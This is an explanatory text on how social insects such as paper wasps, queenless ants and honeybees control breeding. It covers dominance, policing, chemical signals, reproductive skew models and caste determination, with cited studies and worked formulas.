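Researchers could test whether acquiescence is learned or evolved by protecting every worker-laid egg in a honeybee colony while leaving the queen and brood in place. If workers learned restraint from losing eggs, more of them should soon begin to lay. If the restraint is an evolved response to the queen and her brood, most should remain sterile, even though laying would now increase their fitness. More laying would evolve only if the protection lasted for many generations.

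## How do paper wasps and queenless ants keep a monopoly by aggression?

In paper wasps and queenless ants, a female that tries to breed is much more likely to be attacked than a honeybee worker that lays an egg, who usually loses only the egg. Queenless ants have lost the queen caste, or can do without it. Their breeders are gamergates, workers that have mated and lay fertilised eggs. Monnin and Ratnieks (2001) explain in *Policing in queenless ponerine ants* that policing is widespread in these ants because all the workers can breed.

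A rival that can mate threatens a breeder more than a laying honeybee worker threatens her queen, because the rival could produce daughters as well as sons and take over the whole colony. Eating the rival's eggs therefore does not remove the threat, but aggression can if the colony is small enough for the breeder to meet each nestmate often. A breeder that manages 30 encounters an hour would meet each of ten nestmates three times an hour. She would meet each nestmate once in ten hours in a colony of 300, and once in seven weeks in a honeybee colony of 35,000.

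Adejumo, Kikuchi and colleagues (2023), in *A real-time feedback system stabilises the regulation of worker reproduction*, describe physical dominance as the older system, which queen pheromones replaced as colonies became larger. Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that egg-eating by the queen is also particularly common in species with small colonies.

### Dominance in *Polistes*

Paper wasps of the genus *Polistes* build small, open nests. In temperate regions, one or several mated females (foundresses) start a nest in spring, before there are any workers. Foundresses that share a nest are similar in size and age, and early in the season they have similar scents. In several species they fight, though they could avoid this by following a convention, such as giving the highest rank to the first to arrive.

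The winner lunges at the other foundresses, bites them and climbs onto them, while they crouch and keep still. She also eats their eggs and often lays her own in the emptied cells. If she dies, another foundress takes over. If all the foundresses die, one or a few workers breed, and some may even mate.

High-ranking foundresses usually have larger ovaries and more juvenile hormone than subordinates. This correlation does not show whether fertile females win more fights or losing suppresses a female's ovaries. Subordinates also do more of the foraging, which leaves them less energy for eggs.

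*Shared genes related to aggression, rather than chemical communication* compared eight dominant and eight subordinate females of *Polistes metricus* and linked rank to aggression-related genes. The researchers chose pairs of foundresses in which the dominant female had highly developed ovaries and the subordinate had undeveloped ones, so we cannot infer from their sample how closely rank and fertility usually match.

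Dopamine, a brain chemical, may help explain why adult wasps can change roles. According to *Plasticity in Caste-Fate Determination During the Adult Stage in Temperate Polistes Wasps*, dopamine activates the ovaries of workers that breed. Newly emerged honeybee queens have much more dopamine in their brains than newly emerged workers, but in *Polistes* the two castes have similar levels. A *Polistes* worker may therefore need only a rise in dopamine during adult life to start breeding.

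### Suppressed ovaries or eaten eggs?

A dominant female could keep her monopoly by stopping others from producing eggs or by destroying the eggs they lay. In the European paper wasp, *Polistes dominula*, she seems to rely on destroying eggs once the nest has workers. *Direct assessment of queen quality and lack of worker suppression* (Liebig, Monnin and Turillazzi, 2005) found that a healthy, fully fertile queen did not prevent workers from laying. She still produced nearly all the offspring because she selectively destroyed the workers' eggs. Workers also destroyed one another's eggs, but comparatively few of the queen's.

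Liebig and colleagues suggest that workers judge the queen by the amount of brood. This is feasible in a small nest where each egg or larva has its own cell and workers visit the cells regularly. A worker that finds many empty cells has direct evidence that the queen is failing, regardless of her smell or aggression.

In *Polistes chinensis*, the queen and the workers both eat worker-laid eggs, although the queen mates only once. Policing in this species was the weakest in Wenseleers and Ratnieks' comparison. In their small sample, workers were no less likely to have active ovaries with a queen than without one, so there is no sign there that the queen suppresses her workers' ovaries.

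The case for suppression is stronger among foundresses, since subordinates often do have smaller ovaries. But a subordinate might also limit her own reproduction because the dominant female would eat her eggs anyway, or because she is saving energy for a chance to inherit the nest. Smaller ovaries alone therefore don't show that being attacked directly suppresses reproduction.

### The docile queen of *Ropalidia marginata*

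Small colonies do not always depend on force. A colony of *Ropalidia marginata*, a common paper wasp in India, has a single egg-layer who looks like the other females and spends most of her time sitting quietly. The workers attack one another, but neither rank nor age predicts which of them will be the next queen. Foragers receive most of the aggression, which increases when the colony is hungry, so it probably regulates food collection.

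If the queen disappears, one worker suddenly becomes very aggressive. She calms down within days and later becomes the new queen. Her aggression seems to speed up her own development more than it holds back her nestmates.

Researchers have subdued such a worker by applying the contents of the old queen's Dufour's gland to the nest. The queen probably signals her presence to the workers by leaving scent from this gland on the nest. *R. marginata* therefore has the kind of chemical signal usually associated with much larger societies, even though its colonies are small and its workers can mate.

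### *Dinoponera*: marking a challenger

In the Brazilian ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, the breeder, called a gamergate, uses her Dufour's gland against a particular rival. *Pretender punishment induced by chemical signalling in a queenless ant* (Monnin, Ratnieks and Jones, 2002) describes colonies of about 80 workers with a single gamergate. Below her are three to five high-ranking workers that do little work. If she dies, one of them replaces her, usually the beta, who is second in rank.

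A high-ranking worker sometimes challenges the gamergate before then. The two may fight briefly and chase each other through the nest, trampling the brood. In a lull, the gamergate approaches the challenger from behind or the side, rubs her sting against the challenger without piercing her, and runs away. Low-ranking workers then often seize the challenger. Between one and six of them hold her by the legs and antennae, taking turns for up to three or four days. She usually loses her high rank, and occasionally the workers kill her.

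To test whether the chemical mark causes the attack, Monnin and colleagues dissected Dufour's glands from gamergates, betas and low-ranking workers. They cut each gland in half and kept one half for chemical analysis. They chilled a beta from another colony so that she would not struggle, smeared her with the other half, returned her to her nest and filmed her for 30 minutes.

Workers seized betas significantly more often, and held them longer, when the secretion came from a gamergate. Betas lost their high rank in four of the nine trials with gamergate glands, compared with two of the 27 trials with other glands. Because every gland came from a foreign colony, the signal cannot be specific to a colony or to one gamergate. The difference in rank loss is large but rests on only six cases, and the researchers used some betas in several trials. They also could not test venom, though gamergates'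 venom sacs are empty.

Gamergates' glands also contained about three times as much hydrocarbon as those of low-ranking workers, and more of it was in heavy molecules. Betas' glands were intermediate, and their total hydrocarbon content was not significantly lower than that of gamergates' glands. Betas might therefore be able to produce a weak version of the signal, but their glands did not trigger more attacks than those of low-ranking workers.

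### Why low-ranking workers support the breeder

Low-ranking workers have their own reasons to join the attack on a challenger, although it looks like obedience. A *Dinoponera* gamergate mates with one unrelated male, and most of her workers are her daughters. The table shows these daughters' average relatedness to the offspring that each outcome of the challenge would produce, assuming equal numbers of sons and daughters.

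| | Relatedness to the gamergate's offspring | Relatedness to the challenger's offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Gamergate | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Low-ranking worker | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Challenger | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the challenger wins, a low-ranking worker rears nieces and nephews instead of sisters and brothers, and her relatedness to the brood falls by a quarter. She has almost no prospect of breeding herself, since only high-ranking workers replace the gamergate. The colony also loses about six weeks while the new gamergate mates and fully activates her ovaries. It loses a worker too, because the old gamergate dies when a challenger overthrows her.

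The challenger's motive is less obvious, because she is as closely related to her mother's offspring as to her own. She gains by acting before another high-ranking sister takes over, because she would be related to that sister's brood by 0.375 instead of 0.5.

If the gamergate has only recently taken over and is the workers' sister, a low-ranking worker is equally related to the gamergate's offspring and to those of a challenger who is also her sister. Relatedness then gives the worker no reason to intervene, but the delay and the loss of a worker still do.

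These interests may also explain why a beta does not mark the gamergate. If betas could produce the full signal, workers that responded to it would help to overthrow one breeder after another, and selection would favour workers that ignored it. The signal works only as long as responding to it usually protects the breeder that workers do best to keep. Alternatively, the full signal may require fully active ovaries, which betas lack.

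Monnin and colleagues call the attacks punishment, because they make a challenger less likely to try again. The mechanism is unclear. Days of being held may exhaust her, or she may lose rank because she cannot perform the behaviour that maintains it.

### Duels in *Harpegnathos*

The Indian jumping ant, *Harpegnathos saltator*, still produces queens, but its workers can mate and take over reproduction when a queen dies. Its nests can outlast the queen and are worth inheriting, as Peeters, Liebig and Hölldobler (2000) note in *Sexual reproduction by both queens and workers in the ponerine ant*.

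Workers compete for the vacancy by duelling with their antennae. Opachaloemphan, Carmona-Aldana and Yan (2023), in *Caste Transition and Reversion in Harpegnathos saltator Ant Colonies*, explain how to start a tournament in the laboratory with 30 young workers and no breeder. Duelling usually begins within three to seven days, and about a week later some duellers lay eggs. The transition takes around three months and leaves three to six gamergates. The gamergates stay in the nest, often on top of the brood. When they meet other workers, they stand tall and the other workers lower their heads.

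*A simple behavioral model predicts the emergence of complex animal hierarchies* simulated how three kinds of interaction affect rank among ants. Dominance biting, in which one ant gains rank and the other loses it, produced a linear hierarchy on its own. Adding policing, in which an attacked ant loses all her rank, left a single dominant ant. A group of dominant ants emerged only when the model also included duels that raised the rank of both participants. The simulation shows that these behaviours are sufficient to produce a shared monopoly, but it does not show that real colonies produce it this way.

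Workers keep the group of winners small by policing, seizing nestmates whose ovaries are becoming active. They do this without the mark from a breeder that triggers such attacks in *Dinoponera*. An additional gamergate does not overthrow the existing ones, but gamergates work less than other ants. Monnin and colleagues therefore think the workers are keeping an efficient balance between egg-laying and labour.

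The clonal ant *Platythyrea punctata* supports the idea that efficiency alone can be enough reason for policing. Members of a colony are clones of each other, so none gains in relatedness by favouring one layer over another. *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant* nevertheless reports that workers attack additional layers and keep their number low. By changing the amount of brood in each colony, the researchers also showed that policing can make the group more efficient.

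*Harpegnathos* workers seem to recognise a rival by her scent. In *Insulin signaling in the long-lived reproductive caste of ants*, Yan, Opachaloemphan and colleagues (2022) injected workers with insulin, which stimulates egg development. In colonies with established breeders, the treated workers' ovaries grew, but their nestmates did not attack them. Insulin apparently activated the ovaries without producing a breeder's scent. The two normally develop together, so a worker's scent reveals that she is becoming fertile.

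### Turning a breeder back into a worker

Gamergates differ from workers in lifespan, ovaries and brain size as well as rank. Yan and colleagues put the median lifespan at 217 days for workers and about 1,100 days for gamergates. Each ovarian tube in a gamergate has a chain of four to six developing egg chambers, while a worker's has two at most. Gamergate brains are about 19% smaller than those of foragers.

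These changes are reversible. Opachaloemphan and colleagues describe a procedure in which researchers isolate a gamergate for four weeks and then put her in a colony with established breeders. The resident workers attack her. Two months later she no longer lays eggs, and she hunts crickets and spends more time outside the nest chamber.

Within six to eight weeks of losing breeding status, gamergates resemble foragers in brain volume, venom production and scent. Comparable brain changes in honeybees appear to be permanent. Yan and colleagues found that former gamergates had only small, immature egg chambers and a median lifespan of 188 days, close to the 184 days of their worker nestmates. Activity returned to worker levels in more than 60% of the genes whose activity had changed in the ovary and fat body (an organ that stores energy and makes yolk).

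It is difficult to say how much of this is due to policing, because isolation alone reduces fertility. A gamergate's egg-laying gradually fades during the four weeks she spends isolated before she meets the workers that attack her. Researchers move the comparison workers to the same colony without isolating them first. The procedure shows that the changes are reversible, but it does not separate the effects of isolation from those of attack.

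Gamergates' longer life is surprising because in most animals the insulin activity that supports reproduction also shortens life. Yan and colleagues found that gamergates' brains produce more insulin, but their developing ovaries produce a protein, Imp-L2, that blocks some of its effects. In the fat body, the branch of insulin signalling linked to reproduction was more active than in workers, while the branch linked to ageing was less active. This could plausibly explain gamergates' longer life, though the evidence comes mainly from comparing them with workers.

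Insulin did not significantly change how many workers duelled in colonies without a breeder (19% of treated workers, against 27% of controls), but treated workers had more egg chambers (3.2 per tube, against 1.9). *An evolutionarily conserved pathway mediated by neuroparsin-A regulates reproductive plasticity in ants* reports that workers of a related species, *H. venator*, had more eggs with yolk after researchers silenced the gene for the hormone neuroparsin-A. Workers thus seem to keep functional ovaries that hormones restrain, which allows them to compete for a vacant breeding position as adults.

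### *Diacamma*: mutilation and patrol

A *Diacamma* gamergate permanently stops most of her rivals from mating by biting off their gemmae, a pair of tiny appendages on the thorax that every female has when she emerges from the pupa. *Individual experience influences reconstruction of division of labour under colony disturbance* describes the result as an irreversible change into a worker. When a colony loses its gamergate, her successor is therefore a newly emerged female, usually the first, who still has her gemmae.

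Mutilation protects the gamergate's monopoly over daughters, but mutilated workers can still produce sons from unfertilised eggs. In the Japanese species, Kikuta and Tsuji (1999), in *Queen and worker policing in the monogynous and monandrous ant, Diacamma sp*, separated some workers from the gamergate until these workers began to lay, then returned them to their colonies. They kept laying for a while, and both the gamergate and other workers policed them. As in *Polistes chinensis*, the breeder mates only once, so relatedness does not explain why the other workers policed them.

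The gamergate also patrols the nest. Her scent contains compounds that barely evaporate, so it reaches workers only when she touches them. Its effect on their ovaries lasts only about three hours. During her patrols she attacks fertile workers and takes and destroys their eggs.

Contact becomes harder to maintain as the colony grows. Suppose that she touches c workers an hour at random in a colony of n. The chance that a particular worker goes three hours without being touched is:

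e^(−3c/n)

At 30 contacts an hour, this is 17% in a colony of 50 and 64% in a colony of 200. She would need 120 contacts an hour to keep it at 17% in the larger colony.

*Diacamma* gamergates do patrol more in larger colonies, although they probably cannot count their workers. Adejumo and colleagues simulated a simple alternative. In their model, a worker's fertility rises steadily until the gamergate touches her. The gamergate rests for up to 100 time steps between patrols, but touching a fertile worker shortens her rest:

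rest = 100 × e^(−20I)

Here I is her level of activation. It falls by 1% per step and rises on each contact with a worker by a tenth of that worker's fertility score. Touching a worker with a score of 0.5 raises I from zero to 0.05, which cuts her rest to 37 steps. In a larger colony, more workers become fertile between her visits, so she meets more of them and patrols more.

The feedback eventually fails in the simulation because the gamergate cannot reach all the workers in time. Similarly, workers in real colonies of fewer than 100 rarely reproduce, but in larger colonies policing relaxes and workers produce males. One ant may no longer be able to control the rest by touch at that size. But a colony that large is also ready to rear males, so workers may instead have less reason to stop each other.

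## How is breeding shared when several females can lay?

In many wasp and ant colonies, several mated females lay eggs in the same nest. Reproductive skew is the degree to which some of the group members able to breed produce more offspring than others. It is complete when one female produces all the offspring and absent when every female produces the same number.

The simplest index of skew is the top breeder's share, but chance affects it. Two equally fertile females who lay ten eggs between them will often not lay five each. An index called B corrects for this. If N females are present for the same length of time and produce K offspring, and pᵢ is each female's share, then:

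B = Σ(pᵢ − 1/N)² − (1 − 1/N)/K

The first term is the observed inequality, and the second is the inequality expected by chance among equal females. If two females lay eight and two of ten eggs, B is 0.18 − 0.05, or 0.13. It would be 0.45 if one female laid all ten and −0.05 if each laid five. *Determinants and Patterns of Reproductive Success in the Greater Horseshoe Bat* explains that positive values indicate skew, zero indicates a random distribution, and negative values indicate a more even distribution than chance would produce. Two equal females would produce a split of eight to two or more uneven about 11% of the time, so a handful of eggs is weak evidence of skew in a single nest.

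Group size can also distort the comparison. *The multinomial index* shows that older measures of skew inevitably decline as groups grow. This made skew appear to depend on group size in 31 primate species, but the effect disappeared with a corrected index.

### How colonies come to have several breeders

Some colonies have several breeders from the start. In a Michigan population of the paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus*, about half of the nests that produced offspring had several founding queens, according to *Heritable variation in colour patterns mediating individual recognition*. The main benefit is probably that if one foundress dies before the first workers emerge, a partner can finish rearing her brood, which would otherwise die. Female termites sometimes start colonies in pairs when they can't find males, and they survive much better than females that start alone.

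Other colonies begin with one queen and later adopt more, often young queens reared in the same nest. Ant colonies that do this can contain both sisters and distant relatives. Each queen usually lays fewer eggs than a lone queen of the same species.

### The least a subordinate will accept

Sandra Vehrencamp argued in 1983 that the share of offspring a dominant breeder can take is limited, because a subordinate who gets too little will leave. The concession model expresses this argument mathematically, assuming that the dominant decides how to divide the offspring and gives the subordinate just enough to keep her.

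Let a lone dominant produce 1 offspring, the pair k, and a subordinate who leaves x. The subordinate counts her own offspring fully and the dominant's at r, the relatedness between the two females. (A full sister's r is 0.75, and her relatedness of 0.375 to a niece or nephew is indeed 0.75 times her relatedness of 0.5 to her own offspring.) If she receives a share p of the pair's offspring, staying is worth pk + r(1 − p)k to her. Leaving is worth x + r, because the dominant then rears 1 alone. The two are equal when:

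p = [x − r(k − 1)] / [k(1 − r)]

If k is 1.5 and x is 0.4, an unrelated subordinate needs 27% of the offspring to make staying worthwhile. A full sister needs only 7%, because she already gains from the extra nieces and nephews her help produces. If r is above 0.8, a subordinate should stay even without breeding. The required share also falls if she would do worse alone or if her help adds more to the group's output.

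Relatedness does not determine whether the pair should form. If x were 0.6, the two females would produce 1.6 apart but only 1.5 together, so no way of dividing the 1.5 could make both better off.

A strong subordinate may need a larger share of the breeding to keep her from fighting to the death for the nest. In the same example, an unrelated subordinate would need this extra incentive only if she had more than a 40% chance of winning. If r were 0.5, her chance would have to exceed 80%, because winning would mean killing a relative.

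### The most a dominant will tolerate

The restraint model reverses the control over breeding. The subordinate takes as much as she can without provoking the dominant to evict her. Keeping her is worth (1 − p)k + rpk to the dominant, and evicting her is worth 1 + rx. The subordinate's share can therefore rise to:

p = (k − 1 − rx) / [k(1 − r)]

The table gives both limits for k = 1.5 and x = 0.4.

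| Relatedness | Least share that keeps the subordinate | Greatest share the dominant tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

Both females do better together than apart at any share between these limits. The range is wider for sisters than for strangers, so one sister can take a good deal of the other's share without breaking up the group. Reeve and Keller (2001), in *Tests of Reproductive-Skew Models in Social Insects*, infer that close relatives should fight more over their shares, which we would not expect from kinship alone.

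As relatedness rises, the subordinate's share falls under the concession model and rises under the restraint model, so researchers have often tested the two as rivals. But Buston, Reeve and colleagues (2007), in *Reproductive skew and the evolution of group dissolution tactics*, point out that both models predict that whichever female controls the division takes more when her partner is a closer relative. The models differ in who has control, and a correlation between relatedness and skew is informative only if we already know which female that is.

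### A tug-of-war

Perhaps neither female has full control. In the tug-of-war model of Reeve, Emlen and Keller, in *Reproductive sharing in animal societies*, the dominant spends a fraction d of the group's resources on competition and the subordinate spends a fraction s. The group's output falls to 1 − d − s of what it could have been. The dominant's share is d/(d + bs), where b is the effectiveness of the subordinate's effort compared with the dominant's. When neither can gain by changing her effort, the dominant's share is:

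2 / [2 − r(1 − b) + √(r²(1 − b)² + 4b)]

If b is 0.5, the dominant gets 59% of the offspring when the two are unrelated and 65% when they are full sisters. Relatedness has little effect because sisters both compete less. Strength has a larger effect, and if b falls to 0.1, an unrelated dominant's share rises to 76%.

In this model, unrelated females waste half of their potential output on competition, whatever b is. A pair that could produce 1.5 in peace would produce 0.75, less than the dominant could rear alone, so we would expect her to evict the subordinate. The original model leaves out eviction because it does not compare staying with leaving. Later versions do, and some, known as bordered tug-of-war models, combine peaceful concessions with a contest over the remaining offspring.

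The next table shows how skew should change under each model if everything else stays the same.

| Change | Concession | Restraint | Tug-of-war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer relatedness | More skew | Less skew | Little change, or less skew |
| Better prospects alone | Less skew | More skew | No change |
| Greater benefit from grouping | More skew | Less skew | No change |

### Tests in paper wasps

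*Polistes* foundresses are good subjects for these models because they can choose between nesting alone and joining others. Reeve and Keller report that genetic tests of 24 *P. fuscatus* colonies with several foundresses strongly support the concessions model. Skew was higher among full sisters than among cousins, and higher on larger nests. The subordinate's share also fell sevenfold between the early and late brood. This fits the model, because a female who leaves late in spring has little time to start a successful nest.

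Nonacs (2006), in *The rise and fall of transactional skew theory*, is less convinced by this evidence. Groups of sisters and groups of cousins shared breeding differently only in the early brood, and later the dominant produced nearly all the offspring in both. Early daughters may become workers, which would leave a subordinate with few breeding descendants from her share of that brood. Reeve and Keller think that at least half of these daughters leave to breed the following year. The strength of the evidence therefore depends largely on what happens to these daughters, and Nonacs notes that their success is not well measured.

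*Social and genetic structure of paper wasp cofoundress associations* found a different result in another paper wasp, *P. bellicosus*, also using 24 foundress associations. Relatedness either did not predict skew or was negatively correlated with it, and the relative size of the dominant and the subordinate did not predict skew. However, relatedness varied little between the groups, which made any effect it had harder to detect.

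Green, Cant and Field (2014), in *Using social parasitism to test reproductive skew models*, used the parasitic wasp *P. semenowi* to get much more variation. This wasp invades nests of the European paper wasp, overthrows the dominant foundress and uses the remaining females to rear its young. The new dominant is unrelated to her subordinates and usually larger than they are, so the concession model predicts less skew after a takeover, while the tug-of-war model predicts more.

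In one study in Spain, researchers matched 30 parasitised nests with 30 unparasitised ones of similar size. They removed ten eggs from each nest to stimulate laying, collected the nests a week later and genotyped seven to 14 eggs from each. The dominant female had laid 96% of the eggs on parasitised nests and 90% on the others (P = 0.04). She was the only mother on 26 of the parasitised nests and 20 of the unparasitised ones.

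This counts against concessions but supports a tug-of-war less strongly. The difference was small and not significant when one unusual nest was excluded (P = 0.08). The subordinates' ovaries were equally developed in both groups, so there was no sign that they had changed their investment in eggs. Takeovers also happen shortly before the first workers emerge, when subordinates have poor prospects elsewhere and a dominant may need to concede very little to any subordinate.

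Researchers have also asked whether subordinates get enough of the offspring to make staying worthwhile. Nonacs reports that in seven populations of the European paper wasp, groups of two produced on average 3.32 times as much as a lone female. If a subordinate could do as well alone as the dominant could, she should require 30% of the offspring to stay with a stranger but none to stay with a full sister. Yet unrelated foundresses often nest together, and one of them usually lays nearly all the eggs. This is a problem for all of these models because it suggests that some subordinates would do better by leaving.

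One possible explanation is that subordinates are waiting to inherit the nest. By one estimate, though, subordinate paper wasps are unlikely to benefit from inheritance often enough to justify joining distant relatives or strangers.

Nonacs offers a simpler explanation. He compared a wasp that negotiates its share of reproduction according to relatedness with one that always joins an apparent sister and lets her lay all the eggs, but otherwise nests alone. Both misidentified their partner 5% of the time. The negotiator always did better, but never by more than 3%. Selection might therefore be too weak to favor negotiation if the abilities a wasp needs for it reduce its fitness even slightly. This could explain why shares do not follow relatedness, but it explains unrelated groups only if wasps often mistake strangers for sisters.

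It is also unclear how wasps would settle their shares. In earlier experiments, Reeve and Nonacs found that removing eggs changed how often foundresses attacked each other, which they took as evidence of a dispute over breeding. When they and a colleague repeated the work with video recordings, removing eggs had no significant effect on aggression once they accounted for the wasps' activity. The best predictor of a change in one wasp's aggression was a change in the other's. The lunges and bites may therefore regulate activity on the nest and have little to do with dividing the offspring.

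Bees provide some evidence for concessions. *Reproductive concessions between related and unrelated members promote eusociality in bees* (Andrade, Miranda and colleagues, 2016) reports that dominant females of the orchid bee *Euglossa melanotricha* control reproduction but concede part of it to related and unrelated subordinates.

### Ant colonies with several queens

*Behavioral Plasticity in Ant Queens* notes that in most ant species with several queens, the queens in a mature colony rarely fight and contribute about equally to the offspring. In a few species, only one of several mated queens breeds.

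Queens of the ant *Leptothorax acervorum* share breeding in some populations but not in others. In the large conifer forests of Europe and Asia, all the queens in a colony lay eggs. In marginal habitats, including mountains in central Spain, queens form a hierarchy and only the highest-ranking one lays. Queens are less closely related in the populations where they share breeding, as the concession model predicts. But skew varies little between colonies of the same population, so the difference between populations could be genetically fixed rather than a response to relatedness.

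The queens' behaviour is at least partly flexible. In *Queen–worker ratio affects reproductive skew in a socially polymorphic ant*, Walter and Heinze (2015) report that queens from low-skew populations begin to fight when researchers increase the number of queens per worker. In *Queen dominance and worker policing control reproduction in a threatened ant*, Trettin, Haubner and colleagues (2011) attribute the monopoly in the Spanish colonies to policing by workers as well as dominance among queens. None of the two-female models includes a third party, such as the workers, that can decide the outcome.

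In some other ants, such as the red imported fire ant, the Argentine ant and young colonies of the black garden ant, a queen lays fewer eggs when another queen is present or when she smells one. The queens in these colonies are distant relatives or unrelated. *Relatedness modulates reproductive competition among queens in ant societies with multiple queens* (Helanterä, Ozan and Sundström, 2023) tested whether kinship changes this response in *Formica fusca*, whose nests often contain both close and distant relatives.

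The researchers took three queens from each of 15 Finnish colonies, gave each queen about 50 workers and counted her eggs after five days. They then killed one queen from each colony and extracted the scent from her body. The other two spent five days alone, one with a glass bead carrying the dead queen's scent and the other with a bead carrying only solvent. The researchers renewed the treatment every 12 hours, and the person counting the eggs did not know which queen had received which bead.

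On average, queens exposed to the scent laid 2.5 eggs a day and the controls laid 2.0, which was not a significant difference (P = 0.15). But the response depended on both the rival's fecundity and her relatedness (P = 0.001 for the interaction). When the rival had laid many eggs, the exposed queen laid fewer eggs than the control if the rival was a close relative, and more if she was distantly related.

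The result makes more sense if queens use the scent as information, because a scent that simply suppressed rivals would not have this effect. A queen loses little by leaving the laying to a fertile sister, especially if she can save her own eggs for later in the season, but she gains nothing comparable by leaving it to a stranger.

The evidence is preliminary. Fifteen colonies are few for detecting an interaction, and the effect disappeared when the researchers used the average relatedness in the colony instead of the relatedness between the two queens. For the effect to be real, queens would therefore have to recognise individual kin, which is rare within insect colonies, although *F. fusca* eggs do carry scents that differ between mothers. The conditions were also unnatural, and without workers, laying fell from about 20 eggs a day to about two.

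If queens behave this way in whole colonies, skew among the eggs should be higher when the queens are closely related. *The past, present and future of reproductive skew theory and experiments* (Nonacs and Hager, 2011) reports that an earlier laboratory study of the same species found the opposite, and also found that workers determined the skew. Workers can favour some queens' brood over others', so a queen's share of the eggs may differ from her final share of the offspring.

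Measured skew also depends on which offspring researchers count. In laboratory colonies of the Argentine ant, queens produced similar total numbers of offspring, but when one produced females, the other tended to produce males. Total numbers would show almost no skew, even though the queens contributed very differently to each sex.

### Can the models fail?

Nonacs and Hager reviewed tests of reproductive skew, which is how unequally group members share breeding, in insects, birds, mammals and fish. Within populations, 21 of 27 correlations between relatedness and skew were not significant. Skew correlated significantly with either the group's output or a subordinate's prospects on its own in only three of 18 cases. Nonacs and Hager conclude that animals do not generally adjust their shares of breeding to these factors.

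Such a tally can exaggerate the failure, because small studies often miss real effects, especially when relatedness varies as little as it did in *P. bellicosus*. But so many negative results would be hard to explain if the effects were large.

The models did better at predicting differences between kinds of group. In 16 of 17 species of ants, bees and wasps, skew was at least as high in groups of mothers and daughters as in groups of females from the same generation. A daughter values her mother's offspring about as much as her own, so she has less reason to demand a share of the breeding. But the concession and tug-of-war models both predict this pattern, so it does not help us choose between them.

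This overlap is a serious weakness. Almost any correlation fits some version of the theory, and researchers can choose the version after seeing the data. For instance, Reeve and Keller argued that the *P. bellicosus* results were compatible with concessions. They suggested that most groups had reached the size at which another member would add too little to be worth admitting, and that relatedness matters less in such groups. As evidence, they noted that 79% of the groups had more than two foundresses, compared with 40% in *P. fuscatus*. The explanation is reasonable and testable, since it predicts that removing foundresses should increase aggression, but it also turned an apparent refutation into support.

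The tug-of-war model has a similar problem, because its predictions assume that each extra unit of effort is equally effective. Nonacs and Hager replaced this assumption with S-shaped curves, in which a little effort achieves almost nothing and a lot brings diminishing returns. Closer relatedness could then raise or lower the dominant's share, depending on the curve, and sometimes there was no stable outcome. Nobody has measured the real curve in a wasp or an ant.

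Nonacs and Hager propose testing a prediction common to the models, that each member's share of breeding should give her at least as much inclusive fitness as leaving would, regardless of who controls breeding. Four studies had estimated this, and in three of them subordinates often received less than the minimum. That is much stronger evidence against the theory than a missing correlation.

Even this test depends on knowing how well a subordinate would have bred alone, which nobody can observe once she has joined a group. Researchers use the success of females that did nest alone, but those females may be stronger. If a typical *P. dominula* subordinate could produce only a fifth as much as a lone dominant, the share she should require from a stranger falls from 30% to 6%, and many groups that seem to contradict the theory would fit it. Forcing randomly chosen subordinates to leave and measuring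 how well they breed alone would show how large this bias is.

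## Who decides which larvae become queens?

Paper wasp foundresses compete for the breeding position as adults, but a honeybee female can head a colony only if she developed as a queen. A larva usually gains by becoming a queen, because she would be more closely related to her own offspring than to a sister's. But the colony needs very few queens, since a honeybee queen cannot found a colony without a swarm of workers, and each swarm needs only one queen.

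This puts larvae in conflict with the adult workers, who do best if the colony rears only as many queens as it can use. Ratnieks and colleagues point out that if the workers' mother mated once, it makes no difference to the workers which larvae become queens. In *Kin conflict over caste determination in social Hymenoptera*, Bourke and Ratnieks argue that a colony can produce the castes in the proportions it needs only if this conflict is absent or the larvae have lost control of their own development.

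### How many larvae would become queens if they could?

Wenseleers, Ratnieks and Billen (2003), in *Caste fate conflict in swarm-founding social Hymenoptera*, analysed what would happen in swarming species if larvae controlled their own caste. Suppose that a colony rears Q young queens and W workers, and that every young queen has the same chance of heading a swarm. A larva that becomes a queen has a chance of about 1/Q. If she succeeds, she takes the place of an average young queen, to whom her relatedness is rf. But the colony loses 1/W of its labour, so it produces fewer swarms and fewer males, to whom her relatedness is rm. On this scale her relatedness to herself is 1, and becoming a queen pays when:

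(1/Q)(1 − rf) > (1/W)(rf + rm)

The two sides are equal when the proportion of females that become queens is:

(1 − rf)/(1 + rm)

If the queen is the mother of all the males, rm is 0.25, and the formula gives 20% if she has mated once (rf = 0.75), 40% if twice (rf = 0.5) and 56% if with ten males (rf = 0.3). If she has mated once and workers produce all the males, rm rises to 0.75 and the proportion falls to 14%, because the lost output would have been closer relatives.

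Since only about 0.01% of honeybee females actually become queens, Ratnieks and Wenseleers conclude that adult workers leave the other larvae no alternative.

### Cells and food in the honeybee

Honeybee workers rear future queens in a few large cells and future workers in small ones. The cells stay open while the larvae grow, so the workers can control how much each larva eats. According to *Royal Jelly*, all larvae receive royal jelly, a secretion from glands in the workers' heads, for their first three days, but only future queens keep receiving it. Young larvae in worker cells can still become queens if their diet changes in time, which is how a colony rears emergency queens.

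The two diets differ in composition as well as quantity. A queen larva's jelly has ten times as much pantothenic acid, a B vitamin, as a worker larva's food. Its ratio of glucose to fructose is between 1.2 and 2.5, whereas the ratio in a worker larva's food rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The biologist Masaki Kamakura attributed the jelly's effect to one of its proteins, royalactin, which he found to increase body and ovary size and speed up development. Other researchers have disputed this, and the diets differ in so many ways that it is difficult to isolate a single cause.

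The diet works partly through juvenile hormone. *The Juvenile-Hormone-Responsive Factor AmKr-h1 Regulates Caste Differentiation in Honey Bees* reports that queen larvae have larger hormone-producing glands than worker larvae and more of the hormone in their blood. *Chemical Composition and Nutritional Value of Royal Jelly Samples* links queen development to the silencing of *Dnmt3*, a gene for an enzyme that can change which genes are active by attaching small chemical groups to DNA. Neither finding establishes whether the hormonal change or the silencing comes first.

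A worker's diet seems to restrict the gonads only in larvae that are developing as females, so poor nutrition alone does not explain a worker's small ovaries. In *Feminizer and doublesex knock-outs cause honey bees to switch sexes*, Roth and colleagues report that males developed normal, large gonads on a worker's diet.

Adults may control larval development through more than food. In ants, *Social administration of juvenile hormone to larvae increases body size* found that larvae grew larger when adults passed them juvenile hormone, but the experiment did not test whether the larvae became queens.

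A honeybee larva on a worker's diet could in principle develop into a very small queen. Wenseleers and colleagues suggest that this never happens because such a queen could not lay enough eggs to sustain a colony of 35,000, and because workers could kill her as a larva in her open cell. If they are right, this is another case of acquiescence.

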